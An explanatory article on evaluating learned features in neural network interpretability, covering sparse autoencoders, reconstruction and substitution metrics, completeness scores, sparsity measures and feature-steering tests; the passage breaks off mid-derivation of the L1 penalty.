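# Faithfulness, sparsity and orthogonality in the features used to explain neural networks

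## What are learned features of a network layer, and why ask three things of them?

A neural network computes its answer in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and outputs a new list. The output list for one input is the layer's activation vector, and each position in it is a neuron. Activation vectors often contain thousands of numbers, and people can't read them directly. To explain a network, researchers therefore often train a second, much simpler model to rewrite one layer's activation vectors as *features*, which are numbers that ideally each track one thing a person could recognise, such as legal language in a text or a red patch on a bird's forehead.

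Researchers commonly want these features to be faithful, sparse and orthogonal. Faithful features preserve what the network predicts. Features are sparse if an explanation needs only a few of them, and orthogonal, after the geometric term for being at right angles, if they do not duplicate or interfere with one another.

Faithfulness concerns the network's output. For every possible answer (a species of bird, or the next token, meaning a word or piece of a word), the last layer produces a score called a logit, which has no upper or lower limit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer, so it is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 2.30 if it was one tenth. Training a language model to predict text means lowering this loss, so a rise in it is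 a natural measure of the damage done by altering a layer.

### Why not use the neurons?

A layer already comes with a set of features, its neurons, and using them would save a lot of work if each stood for one thing. Some do, but others respond to several unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three examples that Dreyer and colleagues (2024) found in ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. One neuron responds strongly to lipstick and to wild boars, another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks, and a third to hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term only if a neuron takes large values for two distinct concepts and changing those values alters the network's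 behaviour for both.

Counts of polysemantic neurons can be too high. A neuron that activates on "bank" in a text about rivers and again in a text about money may be responding to the word itself. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that, on inputs containing ambiguous words, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron shared a word form.

The usual remedy is to look for directions instead of neurons. A direction is a vector with one entry per neuron, so it can combine all the neurons in fixed proportions. Two directions $u$ and $v$ can be compared by their cosine similarity, which is their dot product $u \cdot v$ (the sum of the products of their matching entries) divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

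Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a simple case in which looking at individual neurons is misleading but looking at directions is not. If two features lie along the two axes of a two-neuron layer, each neuron carries one feature. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. Many layers allow such a rotation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that applying any invertible matrix to a word embedding, and its inverse to the weights that follow, gives an identical model with completely different neurons. They say the same kind of change is possible in the residual stream, the running total to which all the layers of a transformer add their results.

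Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, is a deeper obstacle. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five synthetic features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features that overlap interfere with each other, so a reading along one direction also picks up something of every overlapping feature that is active. This is tolerable as long as few are active together. If large models work this way, no choice of axes will give every feature its own neuron. Barez and colleagues stress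 that for large language models this remains a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons can also arise in a layer with room for all its features, and methods for undoing superposition can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

The case against neurons is also weaker in some parts of a network than in others. A transformer's MLP blocks widen the activation vector, apply a nonlinear function to each number separately, and narrow it again. Because the function acts on one neuron at a time, the neurons in the widened part are not interchangeable with arbitrary directions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons, those of the narrowed output. They looked for the smallest set of units that would reproduce the language model Llama 3.1 8B's preference for the grammatically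 correct verb. Sets drawn from the widened part were about 100 times smaller than sets drawn from the output, and with a better way of scoring each unit's influence, about 200 neurons nearly reproduced the full preference. The learned features they tested did no better. This is good evidence that few neurons matter for a simple grammatical task, but it doesn't show what else those neurons respond to.

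### Two designs

One way to build learned features is with a *bottleneck* model, which reduces the activation vector to a handful of features. A simple predictor must then reproduce the network's output from those features alone. *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2017) uses this design in its Explanation Neural Network. It explains one prediction, or a choice among a few classes, because a person cannot weigh dozens of factors at once. The features can leave out anything in the layer that has no bearing on that prediction or choice.

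The other way is to expand, giving the second model more features than the layer has dimensions, on the condition that only a few are active (nonzero) for any one input. The intuition, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, is that all the text on the internet involves an enormous number of concepts, but one sentence involves few. Each feature has a feature direction, the vector it contributes when it is active, and the set of these directions is the dictionary. A dictionary with more directions than the layer has dimensions is called overcomplete. For *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark of interpretability methods, researchers trained 16,384 features on the 4,096-dimensional activation vectors of Llama 2 7B. Peng and colleagues also distinguish a feature, which is a number, from a concept, which is a quality that an input has or lacks. A feature is interpretable when its values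 follow a single concept.

The standard tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It has an encoder, which computes the features $c$ from the activation vector $x$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation vector from the features:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_d c + b_d = b_d + \sum_i c_i d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which is how a feature can be entirely off. The number $c_i$ is the value of feature $i$. Its feature direction $d_i$ is the $i$-th column of the matrix $W_d$. The result $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to make

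$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |c_i|$$

as small as possible. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the right-hand term is a charge for activity, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used nearly this form, with one shared matrix for encoder and decoder and no offset $b_d$.

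In a two-dimensional example, Shi and colleagues place three directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another, so every pair has a cosine similarity of −½. We can use these directions as the rows of $W_e$ and the columns of $W_d$, with the offsets set to zero. If only one feature is present, at value 2, the encoder's dot products are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and the decoder returns the activation vector exactly. The layer can therefore represent three features in two dimensions without error, provided only one is present at a time. If two are present at value 1, both come out as ½ and the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. If all three are present equally, the directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, so no decoder could distinguish this input from one with no features present.

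### Why one demand is not enough

Any single demand is easy to satisfy with features that explain nothing.

The network's own output, used as the only feature, is perfectly faithful because it predicts the output exactly. Qi and colleagues raise this problem with their own design, since a bottleneck that learns only to mimic the output may simply copy it, so that the explanation of "goldfinch" is the goldfinch logit. This solution also satisfies sparsity and orthogonality, because a single feature is about as sparse as an explanation can get and there is no other feature for it to overlap with. Excluding it requires a further condition, such as that the features also rebuild at least part of the activation vector the output came from.

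The raw neurons represent the layer's activations without any loss, and their axes are exactly perpendicular, but they are not sparse. In the residual stream, almost every neuron is nonzero on every token, so a full account of one token is a list of thousands of numbers, no simpler than the activations it is meant to explain.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the data vary along them. No other linear encoder and decoder with the same number of features has a smaller squared reconstruction error. But PCA does not require each component to be inactive on most inputs, and a direction along which the data vary a lot may mix many concepts. Barez and colleagues add that requiring perpendicular directions can itself be harmful, because the features in a network probably correlate and partly overlap, and PCA cannot represent them that way.

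Cunningham and colleagues tested this on small language models. They had a language model describe a feature from texts on which it was active, then use the description to predict the feature's values on other texts. They scored each feature by the correlation between the predicted and true values. In early layers the SAE features scored far above principal components, neurons and random directions, but the lead shrank with depth and had almost gone by the final layer. The scores were not high in absolute terms, with the first five features in one dictionary ranging from −0.11 to 0.57. In a more direct experiment, they edited a layer so that the model would complete a sentence with a different person's name. They could do this by changing fewer SAE features than principal components, but the advantage vanished when they trained the dictionary without the sparsity penalty.

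On its own, though, sparsity is the easiest requirement to satisfy trivially. A code of all zeros has no active features on any input, but the decoder then returns the same constant vector every time. A less obvious trick is to halve every feature value and double the length of every feature direction, which halves the penalty $\sum_i |c_i|$ but leaves the reconstruction and the number of active features unchanged. Barez and colleagues say this is why SAE training typically fixes the length of every direction at 1.

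A dictionary of features can be faithful and sparse but still useless. For example, a dictionary with one direction for every activation vector in the training data reconstructs each vector perfectly using a single active feature. But this is just a lookup table, in which two nearly identical inputs have separate, nearly identical directions and no feature captures what they have in common. The SAE's training objective doesn't penalise exact duplicates either, since two copies of a feature at value 3 add the same vector to the reconstruction as one copy at value 6 and incur the same penalty. Detecting these problems requires a third criterion, about how the features relate to one another.

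### Where the demands come from

Sparsity has the longest history of the three. Barlow (1961) and Field (1994) suggested that brains represent what they perceive with sparse signals, and when Olshausen and Field (1996) decomposed natural images on that principle, the components resembled the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex. In the sparse coding that grew out of this work, one looks for a dictionary $D$ and a code $z$ with few nonzero entries such that $x \approx Dz$. Older methods search for a new code for every input, which Barez and colleagues consider too slow for modern language models. An SAE's encoder computes the code in one step. Like sparse coding, the basic SAE has no term in its objective for the network's output or the angles between directions.

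The Explanation Neural Network (2017) combined terms for all three demands in a single objective, although its sparsity term counts something other than active features. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) designed networks whose prediction is, in the simplest case, a sum of concepts, each multiplied by a relevance score that depends on the input. They proposed a similar list of three minimal requirements for the concepts. *Fidelity* means that the concepts preserve the relevant information about the input. *Diversity* means that a few non-overlapping concepts suffice to represent an input. *Grounding* means that a person can understand a concept immediately. *Q-SENN* (2023), a later design for self-explaining image classifiers, includes measurements of all three.

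Fidelity, diversity and grounding correspond only loosely to faithfulness, sparsity and orthogonality. Fidelity concerns the input, since a self-explaining network has no earlier network to be faithful to. (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use "faithfulness" in a separate list of requirements for explanations, for whether the relevance scores reflect each concept's true importance.) Diversity combines sparsity and non-overlap, but they enforced it through sparsity alone, which is risky, as the case of the duplicated feature shows. Grounding has no counterpart. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola called it the more subjective requirement and addressed it by showing people the training examples on which each concept was strongest, whereas a computer can score features on faithfulness, sparsity and orthogonality without anyone looking at them.

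## What does it mean for features to be faithful, and how is it tested?

Researchers have four ways to test whether features preserve what a network predicts, and the same features can pass one test and fail another.

A *reconstruction* test measures how closely the decoder can rebuild a layer's activation vectors from the features. It doesn't use the network's output. In an *imitation* test, researchers train a new predictor, known as a surrogate readout, on the features and check how well its answers match the network's. In a *substitution* test, they replace the original activation vector with the reconstruction, run the network's own later layers, and compare the result with the original output. In an *intervention* test, they change one or a few features to see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. If a feature supposedly stands for "this city is in France", replacing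 it with the equivalent for Japan should change the country the model names, but not the language it gives for the city's inhabitants.

Researchers train bottleneck models to imitate the original network, and the basic SAE to reconstruct the network's activations. They usually check the SAE afterwards by substituting its reconstructions for the activations in the network. Some later methods also include the network's output in the SAE's training objective.

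### Why a good reconstruction can give a bad output

The tests can give different results even for a layer with two neurons, whose activations are $x_1$ and $x_2$. Suppose $x_1$ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, while $x_2$ is independent of $x_1$ and equals 1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half. The later layers use only $x_2$, giving the answer "yes" a logit of $3x_2$ and the answer "no" a logit of 0. "Yes" is correct when $x_2$ is 1, and "no" is correct when it is −1. The correct answer therefore has a probability of 0.953 on every input, and the loss is 0.05.

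Suppose the explanation can use only one feature. If that feature is $x_1$, the reconstruction is $(x_1, 0)$. Its average squared error is 1, out of a total variance of 101, so it captures 99% of the variance. But the later layers receive 0 instead of the $x_2$ they depend on, so both answers get a probability of one half and the loss rises to 0.69. If the feature is $x_2$, the reconstruction is $(0, x_2)$. This captures only 1% of the variance but doesn't change any output.

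PCA, like any other linear method that minimises squared error, would select the useless feature. An SAE has the same bias because its reconstruction error depends only on the size of a mistake, not on whether later layers respond to the direction of that mistake.

### Measuring the reconstruction

To score a reconstruction, researchers take activation vectors $x^{(k)}$ that they did not use in training, encode and decode each one, and compare the total squared error with that of a trivial alternative, which is to return the mean activation vector $\mu$ every time:

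$$\text{NMSE} = \frac{\sum_k \|x^{(k)} - \hat{x}^{(k)}\|^2}{\sum_k \|x^{(k)} - \mu\|^2}, \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \text{NMSE}$$

NMSE is the normalised mean squared error, and FVE is the fraction of variance explained. An FVE of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, 0 means it is no better than predicting the mean, and a negative value means it is worse than that. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) uses FVE, where higher is better, while *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) reports NMSE, where lower is better.

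Some papers divide the error by a different quantity. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026), for example, reports the relative error $\|x - \hat{x}\| / \|x\|$, which divides the length of the error by the length of the activation vector. This can make a reconstruction look much better than the FVE does if the mean activation is far from zero. Suppose half the activation vectors are $(10, 1)$ and half are $(10, -1)$. Always returning $(10, 0)$ gives a relative error of only about 10%, but an FVE of 0, because the reconstruction is the same for every input.

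Reconstruction scores take little compute because they can be calculated from saved activation vectors without running the network again. Unlike the other scores here, they don't measure anything about the network's output.

### Imitating the output

In the simplest imitation test, researchers fit a readout to the features, with the network's own outputs as its targets, and measure its error on new inputs. Qi and colleagues score their Explanation Neural Network on faithfulness in two ways of this kind. For a classifier, a natural score is *top-1 agreement*, the share of $N$ inputs on which the two predictors rank the same answer first:

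$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_y p_y(x^{(k)}) = \arg\max_y q_y(x^{(k)})\right]$$

Here $p$ is the network's distribution over answers, $q$ is the readout's, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The same formula works for a substitution test, with $q$ as the output after the substitution.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a way to test whether a set of concepts is sufficient to explain a classifier's predictions. Each concept is a vector of length 1 in activation space. The test lies between imitation and substitution. Earlier methods could find concepts that mattered to a prediction, but did not show how much those concepts left out.

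Their procedure splits the network $f$ at one layer, into a lower part that produces the activations and an upper part $h$ that turns them into a prediction. For each piece of the input, such as a patch of an image, they take the dot product of the activation vector with every concept direction, set values below a threshold to zero, and rescale the resulting list to length 1. These lists together are the concept scores $v(x)$. They then train a small network $g$, with one hidden layer of 500 units, to turn the concept scores back into activations that the upper part can use. The completeness score compares the accuracy of this detour with the accuracy of the original network:

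$$\eta = \frac{\max_g P\left[y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v(x)))\right] - a_r}{P\left[y = \arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\right] - a_r}$$

The label $y$ is the correct answer, and $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. In an invented example with ten classes, random guessing is right 10% of the time, and the network is right 90% of the time without the detour and 82% with it. The completeness is then (82 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 0.9.

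Yeh and colleagues kept the network's upper layers instead of training a completely new predictor on the concept scores, so that the resulting score would take account of the particular network under study, and because training $g$ alone takes less computation than training a replacement for everything above the layer.

They also give an example in which each concept is useful only with all the others. A network takes $m$ independent concepts as input, each present half the time, and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are present. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can still only guess the output, so the completeness of any $m-1$ concepts is 0, and the completeness of the full set is 1. A method that scores concepts one at a time, by how strongly the output responds to a small change in each, could miss all of them.

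When there is one concept, either present or absent, and the network's prediction $f(x)$ is either 1 or −1, the score has a simple form. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) contains a proof that the main term, before the rescaling, is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell} \left|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid c = \ell]\,\right| \cdot P(c = \ell)$$

where $c$ is the concept and $\ell$ runs over its two values. Suppose the concept is present in half of the inputs, and the network predicts 1 on 90% of those and −1 on 60% of the rest. The averages are 0.8 and −0.2, and the formula gives 0.75. This is just the success rate of the best guess anyone could make about the network's prediction from the concept alone: 90% when it is present, 60% when it is absent. The formula also avoids training $g$, which the paper notes can take a long time.

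That version counts matches with the network's prediction, but the original definition counts matches with the correct label. The difference matters if the network makes mistakes. If a network and a concept-based predictor are each right on 90% of inputs, the concepts have a completeness of 1, even if the two fail on entirely different inputs and so agree on only 80%. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes how to use the original definition on a dataset without a network, by replacing the layers with identity functions and the network's prediction with the label. Completeness then measures whether the concepts are sufficient for the task, which may be useful to know but isn't faithfulness to a model.

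An imitation test is generally easier to pass than a substitution test, because a trained readout can correct systematic mistakes in the features. In the two-neuron layer, suppose a feature equals $-x_2$ and the decoder writes it back along the second axis with the sign unchanged. A surrogate readout can reproduce every output just by learning to flip the sign. Under substitution, the later layers receive $-x_2$ and favour the wrong answer every time, giving a loss of 3.05. Any features that pass the substitution test could also pass an imitation test with a sufficiently flexible readout, since the decoder followed by the network's later layers is itself a readout.

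A poor imitation score is harder to interpret, because the readout may be too simple to use the information in the features. A readout that only takes weighted sums cannot compute whether an odd number of concepts are present, so it would fail in the example from Yeh and colleagues even though the features contain all the necessary information.

### Substituting the reconstruction

For a language model, a substitution test takes three forward passes (complete runs of the network) over the same text:

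1. Run the model unaltered and record its average cross-entropy loss, $H_{\text{orig}}$.
2. Run it with the layer's activation vectors set to zero, which researchers call zero-ablation, and record the loss $H_0$.
3. Run it with each of the layer's activation vectors replaced by its reconstruction, and record the loss $H^*$.

The plainest result is the rise in loss, $H^* - H_{\text{orig}}$, often called the delta loss. It needs only the unaltered run and the run with reconstructions. The zero-ablated run supplies a scale for it:

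$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_0 - H^*}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}}$$

A score of 1 means the substitution did no damage, and 0 means it did as much damage as deleting the layer's activations. This score is the main reconstruction measure in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight evaluations for SAEs on language models. The benchmark computes it on 3,200 sequences of 128 tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. It leaves out the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text or fill empty space, because some SAEs were not trained on them.

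Suppose the unaltered model has a loss of 2.0, the zero-ablated model 10.0, and the model with reconstructions 2.4. (These numbers are invented.) The loss recovered is

$$\frac{10.0 - 2.4}{10.0 - 2.0} = \frac{7.6}{8.0} = 95\%$$

Another way to remove a layer's contribution is mean-ablation, which replaces every activation vector with the average one. This usually does less harm, since the later layers still receive a vector of a familiar kind. If the mean-ablated loss is 5.0, the same features score

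$$\frac{5.0 - 2.4}{5.0 - 2.0} = \frac{2.6}{3.0} \approx 87\%$$

Only the definition of total failure differs between the two cases. The features, the model and the delta loss of 0.4 are the same. Two papers' percentages are therefore comparable only if both papers ablated the same layer of the same model in the same way. Because the loss is a logarithm, a rise of 0.4 means that the geometric mean of the correct token's probability has fallen to $e^{-0.4}$, or 67%, of what it was. This is a substantial loss of ability for a score of 95%, and it is a good reason to report the delta loss next to the percentage.

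Cross-entropy can't register a change among the tokens that did not come next, and on average over a text a gain in one place can cancel a loss in another. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the model originally gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and two other tokens 0.3 and 0.2, and after the substitution gives them 0.5, 0.05 and 0.45. The cross-entropy loss is unchanged, and the correct token is still the most probable. But the KL divergence is 0.38 with the original distribution as $P$, and 0.28 with the original as $Q$. Because the order of the distributions matters, a paper has to state which order it used.

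Karvonen and colleagues put the altered distribution first, and scale the result in the same way as the loss:

$$\text{KL score} = \frac{D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{ablated}} \,\|\, P_{\text{orig}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{SAE}} \,\|\, P_{\text{orig}})}{D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{ablated}} \,\|\, P_{\text{orig}})}$$

Karvonen and colleagues needed the KL score to compare SAEs on the finished Pythia-1B, an open language model, with SAEs on the same model with its random starting weights. The loss recovered has no meaning for the random version, which cannot predict text. The SAEs on the finished model had a better (higher) scaled KL score but a worse (also higher) unscaled KL divergence. Karvonen and colleagues expected this, since a random network's output is close to noise whatever happens in its layers, which leaves little damage for a reconstruction to undo.

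### What current SAEs score

The following values are for Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2.6 billion parameters and activation vectors of 2,304 numbers. In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on the residual stream at two of the model's 26 layers. They allowed either 40 or 80 active features per token and measured the loss recovered against zero-ablation.

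| Layer | Active features per token | Variance explained | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40 | 91% | 98% |
| 12 | 80 | 92% | 99% |
| 20 | 40 | 86% | 97% |
| 20 | 80 | 88% | 98% |

The reconstruction misses 8% to 14% of the variance, but only 1% to 3% of the loss. The layers also differ less in the output than in the activations. With 40 active features, layer 20 is five percentage points behind layer 12 on variance and one point behind on loss.

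The same paper contains a real counterpart to the two-neuron example. For each layer, Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues estimated how a small change to the activation vector affects the model's final layer, on average over 1,000 short prompts. They called the 1,536 directions of activation space with the strongest effect "live" and the remaining 768 "quiet". Deleting the quiet part of every activation vector, with no SAE involved, left 95% of the loss recovered at layer 12 and 92% at layer 20. The quiet third of the directions therefore matters much less than the rest, but it still affects later layers, unlike $x_1$ in the example. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues point out that their measure is an average, so a direction that is quiet overall may be important in particular contexts.

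They also trained SAEs on the live part alone. These explained 79% to 86% of the variance in that part. They recovered 89% to 94% of the loss when the quiet part was missing, and 99% in every case when the exact quiet part was restored. Most of the damage therefore came from deleting the quiet directions, and very little from describing the live ones with a few dozen features.

Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs of seven types, which differ mainly in how they determine which features are active. The SAEs were trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of the smaller Pythia-160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features and an L0 between 20 and 1,000. For the largest dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B, the types differed most at an L0 below 100. In that range, SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest feature values, either per token (TopK) or on average over a batch of tokens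 (BatchTopK), recovered the most loss, and basic ReLU SAEs recovered the least. Most of the differences shrank at an L0 between 100 and 500, though ReLU SAEs still recovered less than the others. Larger dictionaries generally recovered more loss for all the types.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, June 2026) describes a set of SAEs for the Qwen3 models and evaluates them by variance explained and delta loss. For Qwen3-1.7B, the researchers trained SAEs at every layer on the residual stream, the output of the MLP block, and the output of the attention block, which moves information between tokens. These SAEs had 16,000 or 65,000 features and a target L0 of 80 or 160. Doubling the L0 hardly affected the variance explained but generally improved the delta loss. The additional active features therefore supplied information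 that later layers use but that accounts for little of the variance.

Depth had a large effect too. In the residual stream and the MLP outputs, substitution did little harm in the first two layers, considerably more in the next few, and then gradually less towards the end of the network. He and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that early layers hold simple local features and that the layers just after them mix these in ways that are harder to rebuild.

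For Qwen3-4B, the two scores rank the sites differently. SAEs on attention outputs explained a high share of the variance, while those on MLP outputs in the middle layers explained notably less, but the MLP reconstructions preserved the model's performance better. This looks like the two-neuron example at full scale. However, each FVE is relative to the variance at its own site, and the sites may differ in how much they contribute to the residual stream, so the same share of missing variance may not mean an equally large error.

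Comparisons at a single site avoid that problem. In *Beyond Redundancy*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) built an SAE from many small autoencoders, several of which process each token, and applied it to layer 8 of GPT-2. On web text, its squared error was 37% to 43% below that of the next-best method when 32 to 128 features were active. On biomedical questions, it again had the lowest error in nearly every setting, but its loss recovered was only comparable to a TopK SAE's, and slightly worse when four or fewer features were active. The methods were matched on computation rather than size, so the new SAE had 24,576 features and the TopK SAE had 768, yet the new SAE's large advantage in reconstructing activations became a small one in the output.

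Some papers report a ratio of two scores, which can be mistaken for a score itself. Mendoza-Smith compressed an SAE for Qwen2.5-3B by allowing each feature direction only seven nonzero entries, so the decoder had 293 times fewer numbers to learn. The compressed SAE recovered 84% as much of the loss as the ordinary SAE did. For example, if the ordinary SAE recovered 95% of the loss, the compressed one recovered about 80%.

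Substitution can also be used to test SAEs on tasks other than next-token prediction. Park and colleagues trained SAEs on SimLM, a search model that turns queries and documents into vectors and ranks documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. They then ran searches with reconstructed vectors in place of the originals. The NMSE was 0.19 with 32 active features and 0.11 with 128. With 32 features, the share of relevant documents among the first 1,000 results was still 98% of its original value. But a score based on how close to the top a relevant document ranks fell to 80% of its original value, and reached only 90% with 128 features. Rough reconstructions therefore affected the order of the top results more than the coarse sorting of documents. Top-1 agreement and KL divergence can differ in a similar way, because the most probable token may stay the same while the rest of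 the distribution changes.

### Changing a feature

None of these tests shows that an individual feature does what its description implies. Testing that requires intervening on the feature itself. For example, the lookup-table dictionary passes the substitution test perfectly on its training data, but it contains no feature for "France" to change.

Karvonen and colleagues adapted such a test from RAVEL. They take a prompt about Paris and one about Tokyo, and encode the activation vector at the last token of each city's name. They copy the values of selected features from the Tokyo encoding to the Paris encoding, decode the result, and put it back into the model. If the selected features carry the country and nothing else, the model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The Cause score measures how often the intended attribute changes, the Isolation score measures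 how often the other attributes stay the same, and the final score is their average. To select the features, they train a mask on 7,000 examples and test it on 3,000 others. A supervised method that learns its own directions scored 0.87, which they use as a practical upper limit for SAEs.

Editing features in this way changes the activation vector for two reasons, because the decoder introduces its usual reconstruction error as well as the intended change. Researchers can remove the error by adding back the part of the original vector that the reconstruction missed. If they raise feature $i$ by an amount $\delta$, the new activation vector is then

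$$(\hat{x} + \delta d_i) + (x - \hat{x}) = x + \delta d_i$$

The reconstruction cancels out, so the effect of this edit depends only on the feature direction $d_i$ and the later layers. An SAE that reconstructs activations poorly can therefore contain features that pass an intervention test. Two other evaluations by Karvonen and colleagues delete a few features and measure the effect on classifiers that take the activations as input. In both, they add back the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. They leave it out of their version of RAVEL because including it lowered the scores, often by about 0.02.

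Adding a multiple of a feature direction to the activations is also called steering. He et al. looked for a feature that would make Qwen3 models refuse requests. They picked candidates that were active throughout a typical refusal, tried each one, and kept the most effective. They then added its direction to the residual stream at every token except the first, expecting the model to refuse both harmful and harmless requests. On XSTest, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts, Qwen3-4B's refusals rose from 69% to 95% on unsafe prompts and from 3% to 52% on safe ones. The direction clearly has the predicted kind of effect, but the model still did not refuse almost half of the safe prompts. The effect also depended on the steering strength, and at high strengths refusals of unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero.

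As a control, He and colleagues steered with a random feature, and refusals of unsafe prompts fell from 69% to 2%. They take this to mean that random steering disrupts the model indiscriminately. It is hard to conclude more, because their scoring counts a reply as a refusal only if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so a garbled reply would count as compliance. An intervention should therefore test a prediction that general damage to the model could not fulfil. The rise in refusals meets this standard better than a fall would have, because a damaged model is unlikely to start producing refusal phrases.

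## What is being counted when features are called sparse?

"Sparse" can mean that a dictionary has few features in all, that few are active on any one input, that few contribute to a given prediction, or that each feature direction has few nonzero entries. Researchers who train SAEs nearly always mean that few features are active, and they measure this with L0.

A set of features can be sparse in one sense and dense in another. The table shows invented codes for four inputs.

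| Input | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 | Feature 6 | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

L0 is 2, so each input has a short code. But feature 1 is active on every input and feature 6 is never active, which leaves five usable features. If the output is a weighted sum of the features and feature 1 has a weight of zero, only one feature contributes to each prediction. We can't infer the feature directions from the codes, and each direction could have a nonzero entry for every neuron in the layer.

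### Counts other than L0

A dictionary's size can be misleading because training often leaves some features "dead", meaning they almost never activate. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, mention an earlier SAE with 34 million features, of which only 12 million were alive.

L0 also differs from the number of features that affect a prediction. It is the average number of active features per token at one layer, but a language model's prediction can depend on every earlier token. With an L0 of 40, a 100-token prompt has about 4,000 active feature values at that layer, many of which may not affect the next word. Finding the ones that do requires interventions, as in Arora and colleagues' search for the neurons responsible for verb agreement.

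Gao and colleagues measured the reverse quantity, the number of outputs a single feature affects. They deleted one active feature at a time from GPT-2 small and recorded the change in every logit, at that token and later ones. From these they calculated an effective number of affected outputs, which equals $n$ if the effect is spread evenly over $n$ of them. A typical feature affected 10–14% of the outputs, while a residual-stream neuron affected 60%. Features had narrower effects in SAEs with more active features per token, until the number of active features came close to the number of neurons, so reducing the number of active features can broaden each one's effects.

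Mendoza-Smith's compressed SAE, the Expander SAE (July 2026), makes the feature directions themselves sparse. Before training, he randomly chooses which neurons each direction can use, 7 of 2,048 in the version for Qwen2.5-3B. As in the ordinary SAE, 64 features are active per token. The neurons don't become easier to interpret, because there are 16,384 features using seven neurons each, so an average of 56 features share each neuron.

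How much the smaller decoder reduces the loss recovered varies by model. At layer 12 of Qwen2.5-3B, the loss recovered fell from 98% to 83%, but at layer 12 of Llama-3.2-1B it fell from 96% to 61%. On the small model Pythia-70M, two language models rated 25 features of each kind for coherence on a scale from 1 to 5. Ordinary features averaged 3.6 and features with seven entries (out of 512) averaged 2.8, while features with 200 entries scored as well as ordinary ones. The choice of neurons also matters. When Mendoza-Smith divided the neurons into separate blocks and confined each 200-entry direction to one block, the share of dead features rose from 0.7% to 6.2%.

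### How training keeps most features off

Training adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in it would alter the objective. A tiny change usually doesn't switch any feature on or off, so penalising the number of active features would usually have no effect on these adjustments. The basic SAE instead penalises the sum of the feature values, $\lambda \sum_i |c_i|$, known as the L1 penalty. This pushes every active feature down at the same rate, so a feature stays on only if it improves the reconstruction enough to offset the penalty.

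The push continues even for features that clearly belong in the code. Suppose one feature is present at strength 3, its direction has length 1, and no other feature is active. If the SAE gives it the value $a$, the objective is

$$(3 - a)^2 + \lambda a$$

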